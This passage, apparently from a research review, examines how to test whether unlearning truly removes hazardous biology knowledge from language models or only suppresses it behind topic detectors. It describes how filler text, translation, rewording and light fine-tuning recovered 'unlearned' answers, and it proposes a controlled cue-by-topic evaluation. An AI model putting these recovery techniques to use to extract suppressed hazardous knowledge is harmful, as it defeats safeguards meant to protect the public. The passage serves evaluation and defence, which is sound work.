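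The 40% is a rough baseline for these models. Zephyr and Llama have more general biology knowledge than the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, so versions without knowledge of the subject would probably score above 40%, which would shrink the remaining shares further. But translating the questions into Hindi may make some shortcuts unusable and lower the baseline for those questions.

The higher baseline also changes how to read a score near 25%, which Li and colleagues set as the goal of unlearning. A model that had lost only the hazardous facts should still score higher than that. Zephyr with RMU scored about 31% while keeping almost all of its MMLU score, so it seems to have lost some ability to reason about the options on this subject, along with whatever facts it lost. This is weak evidence that RMU disrupts the model on this topic, and it doesn't depend on recovering any answers.

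### Invented authors and a model that never met them

Filtering a whole training set is expensive. The contract that covered all the training runs for *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000. *TOFU* (2024) offers a cheaper control, using 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, 20 for each. Researchers train a model on all the pairs, then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They also train a second copy of the starting model on only the remaining 99%, 95% or 90%. No earlier training data mentioned these authors, so the second copy has never been trained on anything about the forgotten ones.

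The standard score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as *TULIP* (2026) explains. For each question, researchers compute a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers with the probability it assigns to the right one. The test measures the largest gap between the unlearned model's distribution of these ratios and the never-exposed model's. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO, treats a p-value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

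The test does recognise ignorance when it is real. *TOFU* compared the three never-exposed models with each other on the forgotten authors, and the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99. It is much less reliable at recognising remaining knowledge. With n questions for each model, a gap passes at the 0.05 level if it is smaller than roughly

1.36 × √(2/n)

The 1% forget set has only 40 questions, so the two distributions can differ by up to about 30 percentage points and still pass. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

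Comparing probabilities directly is more informative. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, a model that had learned about the authors gave the right English answers an average probability of 0.98, and a model never exposed to them gave 0.09. Unlearning in Hindi left the English answers at 0.78, preserving 78% of the gap between the two models. Unlearning in French left them at 0.32, preserving 26%. Unlearning in English reduced the probability to 0.00, below the never-exposed model's 0.09.

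Merchant and Levy (2026) explain in *Divergence Decoding* why falling below that level can be a fault. Someone who wants to test how a model would have invested before the 2008 financial crisis needs it to forget the crisis. But if a careful forecaster at the time would have given a recession a 20% chance, an over-unlearned model would give it a lower chance, making the test misleading.

Their own method, like the routers of Prenkaj and colleagues, erases nothing but can still match a model never trained on the forget set. It leaves the large model's weights unchanged and adjusts its next-word scores using the difference between two small models, one trained with the forget set and one without it. Over a broad range of settings on TOFU, a statistical test did not distinguish the result from a retrained model.

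TOFU is also a limited guide to WMDP because the model learns about the authors in TOFU during brief extra training, whereas it learns biology from thousands of documents spread over the whole training run. Unlearning may therefore affect the two kinds of knowledge differently.

### From "still present" to "topic detector"

A recovered answer that meets all three premises shows that the model still has the knowledge and that some prompts elicit it. A topic detector is one possible explanation for why other prompts don't.

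Unlearning may have added noise to the model's internal state that a long stretch of ordinary text dilutes. This would fit ELM's recovery after Hindi filler. But noise on every prompt should damage answers on every subject, and ELM usually lowers MMLU scores by only a few points. If the noise appears only on biology prompts, something in the model must distinguish those prompts, and that amounts to a detector whose effect is graded. If filler before history questions also raised the unlearned model's scores, general noise would be the better explanation.

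Training on English text may have weakened the link between English wording and the answer without teaching the model to recognise the topic in any language. The Hindi and French results from *Multilingual Amnesia* fit this explanation well, but they also fit a model that has learned to detect only Hindi or French text about the authors.

Detectors that researchers built on purpose show how hard it is to tell forgetting from detection. *ICCU* (2026) compares two systems that screen each query and refuse the forbidden ones. One, a classifier, handled paraphrases well but did much worse when the query was in another language. The other used a multilingual embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numerical representations across languages, and its performance stayed stable under both changes. An unlearned model that fails every paraphrase but answers in Russian could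 therefore contain a detector, and so could one that fails in every language.

The failures on harmless questions that contain a forgotten term are more useful here, because a weakened path from "worker bee" to "21" would not cause them.

Some unlearned models have mainly learned not to write answer letters. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) found that gradient-ascent models often put very high scores on a few rare or irrelevant tokens at the start of a reply. When a fifth option, E, let the models say they didn't know, they strongly avoided A to D and favoured E. A solved example or a second turn might bring the letters back and reveal whatever knowledge remains. The model would then seem to have been detecting biology, when it had only stopped answering test questions. In that case, it would fail equally on history questions.

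Open-book questions provide direct evidence that one method, circuit breaking, acts as a detector. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from paper abstracts and put the abstract containing the answer before each question. The filtered models did well, because a model that never learned a subject can still find an answer in a text about it. When the researchers added circuit breaking, which diverts the model's internal state on harmful text, the models mostly failed even with the answer in front of them. In the bee example, such a model would read that a worker emerges after 21 days and then fail to say how long a worker takes to emerge. Ignorance can't explain that failure, and the models' general test scores had hardly dropped. The tests did not include RMU or ELM.

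Doshi and Stickland deleted the line naming the subject from their prompts because it made the models more likely to refuse. This also suggests that the models detect the topic rather than having forgotten it, since the line doesn't make the question harder and should not matter to a model that has simply lost the facts. But Doshi and Stickland give no figures, and a refusal is only one kind of failure.

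### When no prompt brings the answer back

With RMU, almost no rewording, translation or filler text brought the answers back, yet a little fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored the scores.

That fine-tuning result would mean little if the same training raised the scores of a model with nothing to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, while the models that relied on circuit breaking alone quickly lost their protection. Recovery after unrelated training is therefore good evidence of suppression. It is stronger than the evidence of erasure that any failed prompt provides.

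The text has to be unrelated, though. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology, hoping to confuse them. The models' scores on the hazardous questions often went up. False documents can't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. They offer a similar explanation for why interfering directly with the filtered models' internal states raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores with the options hidden. In both cases, the higher scores looked like recovered knowledge even though the models had little or nothing to recover.

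Broad damage to a model can also make it fail consistently. When Ju and colleagues ran five rival methods on Zephyr, accuracy on WMDP biology fell to 24–26%, and accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 58% to between 23% and 28%. On open questions, the same damage can look like perfect forgetting because incomprehensible replies score close to zero, as *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows for gradient ascent.

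A low score after unlearning also isn't evidence of forgetting if the original model couldn't answer either. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) reports word-overlap scores of only 0.06 to 0.11 for the original Qwen2.5-7B on its three forgotten subjects, which leaves little room to measure forgetting. The same problem arises when a model is tested in a different language from the one it learned the facts in. When Skow and colleagues taught models new facts in one language, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.82 in that language but only by 0.09, on average, when both question and answer were in another. Llama gained usable access to the facts in only 30% of the languages, so we should expect it to fail in the other 70% whether or not unlearning removed them.

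Finally, a test may miss remaining knowledge because unlearning removed only part of the topic. Luo and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a simple score computed from a model's responses can't show whether a whole set was deleted or only some of its members. A tester who asks only about worker bees might report that a model has forgotten beekeeping when it can still answer questions about queens.

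### The test nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published a test of reworded questions, translations or filler text on a model with filtered pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tried other prompt changes. They put 16 solved questions before the test question, used adversarially optimised prompts, hid the answer options and added passages that contained the answer. With the solved questions, the filtered models, which really lacked the knowledge, did worse than the unfiltered model but better than the models with circuit breaking.

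Skow and colleagues come closest, because they measured translations against a copy of each of their 103 taught models that had never been exposed to the facts. But the taught models had learned those facts in a short round of extra training.

The missing test would show how much of ELM's recovery after Hindi filler comes from retained knowledge. If the same filler raised a filtered model's score by several points, those points would have to be subtracted from ELM's gain. O'Brien and colleagues have released the filtered and unfiltered models, so a tester could apply ELM or RMU to a copy of the unfiltered one and give all three models the same prompts.

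Testing the released models would answer only part of the question. Their main training data was English web text, so they may be too weak in Hindi or Russian for translated questions to reveal much. Also, on the 868 questions without known shortcuts, the unfiltered model scores only about nine points higher than the filtered ones, and the sampling error on that difference is more than two points. The test would clearly show a full recovery but not a partial recovery of three points.

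## How can dependence on cues be tested systematically?

A systematic test of cue dependence changes one surface cue at a time, scores every reply the same way, and runs the same prompts on models whose knowledge of the topic is already known. Existing test suites each do part of this.

### What the existing suites vary and control

*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) tests six unlearning algorithms on three datasets, using an auditing framework with five prompt-based ways of extracting knowledge. Preference-based methods, such as NPO, resisted extraction better than refusal-based ones. The results help rank the methods, but a successful extraction doesn't show which feature of the prompt brought the answer back.

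The ReLU suite (Robust Evaluation of LLM Unlearning, unrelated to the activation function) changes the form of the question, as the ORT benchmark does. Ju and colleagues ran it on TOFU and scored both the facts to forget and the facts to keep. After unlearning with gradient ascent or GradDiff, the models gave almost none of the forgotten answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, but their scores also collapsed on the facts they should have kept. Both methods would have looked successful if only the facts to forget had been scored.

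Three 2026 studies test models that handle images as well as text. One of them, *PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), has roughly 24,000 questions about 500 public figures, written using Wikipedia. It includes only questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer reasonably well before unlearning, so a failure after unlearning is unlikely to mean that the model never knew the fact. Each question has two versions, one that names the person and one that shows a photograph and asks about "the person in the image".

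When Guang and colleagues used GradDiff to make the model forget everything about some of the people, its accuracy on the photograph questions fell from 60.4% to 14.0%. On the questions that named the person, it went from 60.0% to 62.3%. The facts were clearly still there, and the photograph was the cue that blocked them. When the model had to forget only the sensitive facts about each person, both scores fell by about 30 points. (One of the four options was always "I don't know" or "None of the above", so the 14.0% probably includes many abstentions.)

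Guang and colleagues also tried new photographs, short prefixes, three rewordings of each question, and instructions that pressed the model to answer. They measured recovery as

(R_after − R_before) ÷ R_before

where R is the word overlap between the unlearned model's replies and the right answers, before and after the change to the prompt. A relative score exaggerates small recoveries. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as 100%, and a rise from 0.40 to 0.50 counts as 25%, although the second model recovered twice as much.

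Their prefixes are also a poor test of the effect of unrelated text. One is "This is a piece of news", but another tells the model to make its best guess even if it is unsure, which also changes how willing the model is to answer. All of the prefixes are a few words long, while the filler that brought back ELM's answers was about 200 words long.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, by Haodong Chen and colleagues, sets stricter rules for rewording. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote three versions of each question. The researchers told it to keep the requested attribute, the reference to the person and the full meaning, and not to add facts, answers or answer options or change the task. They saved the rewrites so that every run used the same ones.

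Chen and colleagues' unlearned model scored 5.0% on the original multiple-choice questions and between 1.7% and 3.9% under four changes to the prompt. These scores count a refusal as wrong, and the model had answered 70% of the original questions with "I don't know." When they took the most probable of the four letters instead, accuracy on the original questions was 15.8%. They did not repeat this forced-choice test under the changed prompts, so a rewording could have made the correct letter the most probable of the four while the model still refused, which would not have affected the published score.

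The third study, *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), applied every change to questions about forgotten people and about people the model should still know. Accuracy was 11.2% on forgotten people and 60.5% on the others without any change, 10.4% and 60.1% with a short prefix, and 12.0% and 60.6% with rewording. The steady scores on the retained people show that the changes did no general harm. The scores on forgotten people are all far below the 25% expected from guessing, which again suggests abstention. They also move in steps of 0.8 points, which implies a set of 125 questions, so the rise from 11.2% to 12.0% is one more correct answer.

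| Test suite | What changes in the prompt | Same changes on facts to keep? | Forced-choice scores under the changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | Filler, rewording, translation, solved examples | No | Yes |
| ReLU suite, as run by Ju and colleagues | Form of the question | Yes | No, but answer probabilities on fill-in-the-blank questions |
| Guang and colleagues | Photograph, short prefix, rewording, pressure to answer | No | No |
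| Chen and colleagues | News passage, rewording, pressure to answer, opening words of the reply | No | No, only on the original wording |
| Ding and colleagues | Short prefix, rewording, pressure to answer, random sampling of replies | Yes | No |

None of the five gives the original model's scores under the same changes. The agreement between the last three is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen's and Ding's teams both took most of their changes from an earlier paper led by Guang.

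### Does the score itself depend on cues?

In *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) tested the scores used to evaluate unlearned models. They unlearned facts in 24 combinations of two models, four methods and three forget-set sizes. They scored each combination before and after using adversarial prompts, training further on a few forgotten examples, reading answers from the internal states, and randomly replacing 5% of the tokens in the target texts. They reasoned that a good score should rank the models in much the same order before and after, so they looked for a strong linear correlation.

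Extraction strength came out best. It is based on how much of the right answer a model must see before it can complete the rest word for word:

extraction strength = 1 − (share of the answer the model needs to see)

A model that can finish an eight-word sentence about bees from its first two words scores about 0.75. Word overlap, which most of the image-and-text studies use to score written answers, was among the least robust measures.

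This criterion can't detect cue dependence by itself. If a change to the prompt doubled every model's score, the correlation would be perfect even though every model had leaked. Extraction strength also gives the model part of the answer, so even a model never exposed to the topic may be able to finish some sentences. Extraction strength is still a sensible second score for written answers when forced choice isn't available.

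Unlearning methods also differ in how much they damage a model. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues average the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original, choosing the mixture so that every method keeps the same performance on other subjects, before they compare forgetting. Gradient ascent removed more and NPO preserved more before this adjustment, but NPO ranked higher after it. The same adjustment would make cue dependence comparable between, say, RMU and SimNPO. But a mixture contains some of the original weights, so its cue dependence may differ from that of the model a developer releases, and testers should report results for both.

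### Crossing the topic with the cue

No published test appears to combine all these controls, so the design below is a proposal assembled from published elements.

A systematic test varies whether the question is about the forgotten topic and whether the cue is present, and tries every combination. If a model has unlearned beekeeping and the suspected cue is technical terms, the four kinds of prompt are questions about beekeeping and questions about other topics, each with and without technical terms.

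| | Beekeeping term present | Beekeeping term absent |
|---|---|---|
| Question about beekeeping | How long a worker takes to develop, in a beekeeper's jargon | The same question in everyday words |
| Unrelated question | The capital of France, with "capped brood" among the wrong options | The same question, with "lunar eclipse" among the wrong options |

Doshi and Stickland's rewordings cover the top row, and Thaker and colleagues' virus test covers most of the bottom one. With "lunar eclipse" in the last cell, both unrelated questions have one option that is plainly out of place, so oddness alone can't explain a difference between them. The two phrases should be about the same length in tokens.

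The tester gives all four kinds of prompt to the original model, the unlearned model and, where one exists, a model never exposed to the topic. The never-exposed model's scores show how a model that doesn't know the topic does on each wording. The tester can check the test itself with a fourth model, the original model instructed to answer every question with "I don't know". This model has lost no knowledge, so a test that reports it as ignorant does not work. When Chen and colleagues gave their original model this instruction, its ordinary accuracy fell to 0%, but its forced-choice accuracy was 43.3%, against 64.2% without the instruction.

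Every answer needs forced-choice scoring, with the four options rotated so that each appears once in each position. In the same study, the unlearned model's forced-choice score rose from 15.8% in the original order to 27.7% over the four orders, while the original model's fell from 64.2% to 56.0%. Measured against the 25% expected from guessing, the share of knowledge left was −23% in the original order and 9% over the four orders.

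A score well below chance is also a reason to look further. If a model's top choice is right only 15.8% of the time on four-choice questions, someone who discards that choice and guesses among the other three will be right 28.1% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 25% expected from chance, but if a model always ranked the right answer last, someone could find it every time by picking the lowest-ranked choice.

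### Changing one cue at a time

Each change should alter one property of the prompt and leave the format, the options and everything else alone.

- **Terms.** The tester replaces "oviposition" and keeps "capped brood", then does the reverse, then replaces both. The answer options need the same treatment.
- **Filler.** The tester lengthens one neutral text in steps of, for example, 50, 200 and 800 tokens, then keeps the length fixed and changes the language, then moves the text to after the question. The text must not contain an instruction.
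- **Language.** The tester translates only the question, then only the options, then both.
- **Text on the topic.** For unrelated questions, the tester puts a paragraph from a beekeeping manual in front, which tests whether the topic spoils whatever comes next.

Removing one term at a time can miss a detector that any one of several terms can trigger. If either "oviposition" or "brood" is enough to trigger the block, removing one of them changes nothing, and the tester might conclude that neither matters. It is safer to start from the plain question, with no technical terms, and add them back one at a time, because each term that triggers the detector then lowers the score by itself.

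The filler and language changes have no obvious "cue present" version for unrelated questions, but the tester should still apply them to those questions to see whether the changes only repair general damage or a lost answer format.

### Checking that a rewording keeps the meaning

A first check is to give the rewriter rules, as Chen and colleagues did. Guang and colleagues also told their rewriter to preserve the meaning strictly. They describe checking the profiles and photographs by hand, but not the rewordings.

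A person who knows the subject should also check that both questions in each pair have the same single right answer. A second reader who does not know the subject can try to answer the plain version to help spot hints.

The tester can also check the rewording by running two models on it. The original model should score about the same on both versions of the questions, since a large drop means that the rewording lost something the question needs. The never-exposed model should score no higher on the reworded version. Averages can hide a few bad questions, so the tester should also compare the probability the never-exposed model gives to the right option in each version of each question, and set aside any question where that probability rises sharply after rewording.

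The tester has to set aside bad questions before looking at the unlearned model's answers, because otherwise it is too easy to find fault with the rewordings that gave an unwelcome result. Keeping only the questions that the original model answers correctly also lets in some lucky guesses. If the model knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses at the other 40, it will get about ten of those right, so about one in seven of the questions kept will be one it didn't know. Requiring a right answer in all four option orders removes most of these.

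### The beekeeping test with numbers

The forced-choice scores in this table are invented, for a test with 400 beekeeping questions in both wordings and 400 unrelated questions with both kinds of odd option. One unlearned model has really lost the subject, and the other retains it but suppresses it when it detects technical terms.

| Model | Beekeeping, jargon | Beekeeping, plain | Unrelated, bee term | Unrelated, other odd phrase |
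|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 77% | 90% | 91% |
| Never exposed | 35% | 37% | 89% | 91% |
| Unlearned, knowledge erased | 36% | 37% | 88% | 90% |
| Unlearned, topic detector | 35% | 67% | 62% | 90% |

On the jargon questions, which are all that a standard benchmark would contain, the two unlearned models are one point apart. To compare the wordings, the tester calculates the share of knowledge left for each, with the never-exposed model's score in place of 25%:

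share left = (unlearned − never exposed) ÷ (original − never exposed)

For the erased model, this is 1 ÷ 46, or 2%, on the jargon questions and 0 ÷ 40, or 0%, on the plain ones. For the detector model, it is 0 ÷ 46, or 0%, and 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The cue effect is the difference between the two wordings:

cue effect = share left without the cue − share left with the cue

This gives −2 points for the erased model and 75 points for the detector model.

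Simply subtracting the original model's change in accuracy from the unlearned model's is misleading when the unlearned model's accuracy is already too low to fall much further. On the plain wording, the original model fell four points and the unlearned model rose by one, so subtraction would show a five-point recovery for the unlearned model.

On the unrelated questions, the models start from about the same level, so simple subtraction works:

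false-alarm effect = (unlearned model's loss when the term appears) − (original model's loss)

When the bee term appears, the original model loses one point, the erased model loses two, and the detector model loses 28. Subtracting the original model's loss gives a false-alarm effect of one point for the erased model and 27 points for the detector model.

Real models will often be less tidy. If the detector model had scored 51% on the plain questions, its share left would have been 14 ÷ 40, or 35%. The tester would then report a detector and a real loss of knowledge, or at least a loss that removing these terms did not undo. The two effects can also disagree:

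| Cue effect | False-alarm effect | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near zero | Erasure, or a precise detector that responds to the meaning of the question |
| Large | Near zero | A weakened link between one wording and the answer, or a detector that needs several cues at once |
| Near zero | Large | A broad detector that also catches the reworded questions, or lost knowledge together with a leftover trigger |
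| Large | Large | A detector that responds to the cue the tester changed |

The open-book questions that O'Brien and colleagues used can help with the ambiguous rows.

### Is the effect larger than chance?

Both wordings of a question ask for the same fact, so the tester should compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this by ignoring the questions that the model gets right in both wordings or wrong in both. It uses only the b questions that the model answers correctly without the cue but not with it, and the c questions where the reverse happens:

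χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the cue made no difference, b and c would be about equal, and a result above 3.84 would come up by chance about one time in twenty.

The detector model got 268 of the 400 plain questions right and 140 of the jargon questions. Suppose that 112 were right in both wordings. Then 156 were right only in the plain wording (b) and 28 only in the jargon wording (c), so χ² is 128² ÷ 184, or 89, which is strong evidence that the wording matters. The erased model got 148 and 144 right. If 84 were right in both, b is 64, c is 60, and χ² is 0.13, as expected from guessing. When b and c add up to fewer than about 25, an exact binomial test is safer.

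McNemar's test shows whether one model's answers changed, but not whether the unlearned model changed more than the original. For that, the tester can calculate the false-alarm effect for each question, which gives a number between −2 and 2, and test whether the average differs from zero. Three wordings of each of 120 questions give 360 replies but only 120 independent facts, so any resampling should draw whole questions with all their wordings.

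On WMDP biology, with 1,273 questions, the standard error of a single score near 30% is

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 1.3 points

The standard error of the difference between two separate sets of questions would be about 1.8 points. Pairing reduces it to about 1.25 points if the model's answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 20% of the questions.

Dividing to get the share of knowledge left magnifies the error. If the original model scores 65% and a never-exposed model 40%, an error of 1.3 points in the unlearned model's score becomes about 5 points in the share, before counting the errors in the other two scores. On the 868 WMDP biology questions without known shortcuts, where the unfiltered and filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored only about nine points apart, the error in the share would be about 18 points. The tester should therefore publish the accuracies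 as well as the shares.

A tester who tries many changes and reports the best one adds a further error. With 20 changes that do nothing, the 20 scores would still scatter around the true value, and the highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

1.87 × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 points

So the best-scoring change would appear to recover 2.4 points even if no change worked. With 42 variants, the number Doshi and Stickland tried, the best would appear to recover about 2.8 points. The 3.2-point gain from Latin filler on Zephyr with RMU is not much above this, while ELM's gains from Hindi filler are many times larger.

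The 2.4-point bias applies if the 20 scores are independent. In practice, a model gives many of the same answers under every prompt, so the scores are correlated and the best one is less inflated. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the bias is multiplied by √0.5, which reduces it to about 1.7 points. Because the correlation is unknown in advance, it's better to split the questions at random, pick the best change on one half and report its score on the other. With 636 questions in the second half, the standard error of a single score rises to about 1.8 points, and the test can reliably detect a gain of about five points. Detecting smaller gains takes more questions.

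Chen and colleagues handle the problem another way. To test whether someone could exploit the order in which their unlearned model ranked the four options, they tried the four rules "always take the first choice", "always take the second", and so on. The best rule was right on 36 of 120 questions, or 30%. A rule fixed in advance would do at least that well by luck about 12% of the time. They calculated that the best of four rules would do so 47% of the time, so the 30% is no evidence of remaining knowledge. The same kind of correction works for changes to the prompt if the tester counts every change tried, including those later dropped.

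### What the design cannot catch

A tester can only measure cues that someone has thought of. Nobody knew that Hindi filler would bring back ELM's answers until Jang and colleagues tried it, and the next unlearning method may be sensitive to something else, such as spelling mistakes or a question written as computer code. If the tester draws 20 changes at random from a defined family, such as all translations into the languages the model knows well, and none brings back the answers, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of the changes in that family would do so (from solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 for p). This bound doesn't cover changes outside the family, and it still allows for some inside it that work, of which a user needs to find only one.

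Changing prompts also cannot reveal knowledge that only retraining can recover. With RMU, a little fine-tuning on ordinary web text restored scores that almost no prompt could. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* therefore separately tests adversarial prompts, further training on the forgotten topic, and further training on unrelated text. It compares the difference between the two kinds of training to the difference between resisting an attacker and coping with unfamiliar data, and argues that researchers should examine both kinds of training together. RMU+LAT, for example, was not robust in every test. Wang and colleagues found that further training on forgotten examples disturbed their scores more than adversarial prompts did.

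A tester who has the model's weights can therefore add a short fine-tuning run on unrelated text, with the never-exposed model as a control. The tester could also run the activation-perturbation audit from *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?*, which disturbs the model's internal state while it answers. These tests go beyond surface cues, so a model could pass the crossed test with both effects near zero and still fail either of them.

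### What an outsider without the weights can run

Someone who can only send prompts to a model and read its replies can still run every change in the design, though scoring is the main difficulty. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If these include the four answer letters, the tester can compute forced-choice accuracy as usual. Otherwise, the tester can ask for a single letter, repeat each question several times with the options in different orders, and take the most frequent letter as the answer. If the model leaves gaps by refusing or writing nonsense, the tester should report raw accuracy, accuracy on answered questions, and the estimate that treats each gap as a guess.

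An outside tester may not have access to the original model, and almost certainly won't have a version that was never exposed to the topic. Other public models can partly replace them. A model of similar ability that has unlearned nothing can confirm that the plain questions are answerable, and a small model that knows little about the subject can show whether the rewording gives the answer away. Neither provides a proper denominator for calculating the share of knowledge left, so the tester should report only changes in accuracy.

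The false-alarm half of the design is least affected by not having the original model. It tests the same model on the same unrelated question with each of two equally irrelevant phrases among the wrong options. A normal model should do about equally well with both, so a drop of 28 points when the phrase comes from beekeeping would be strong evidence of a detector.

An outsider can't tell where the detector is, because a model that has unlearned nothing but sits behind a separate filter could give the same replies as a model with a detector in its weights. The difference hardly matters to someone who only uses the model through that service, but it is the main question for an inspector who wants to know what a thief could get from the stolen weights. The inspector would need the developer to run the same prompts on the model without any filter. Jang and colleagues have published their evaluation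 code, so anyone can run the filler, rewording and translation tests with forced-choice scoring on openly available models and add the missing controls.
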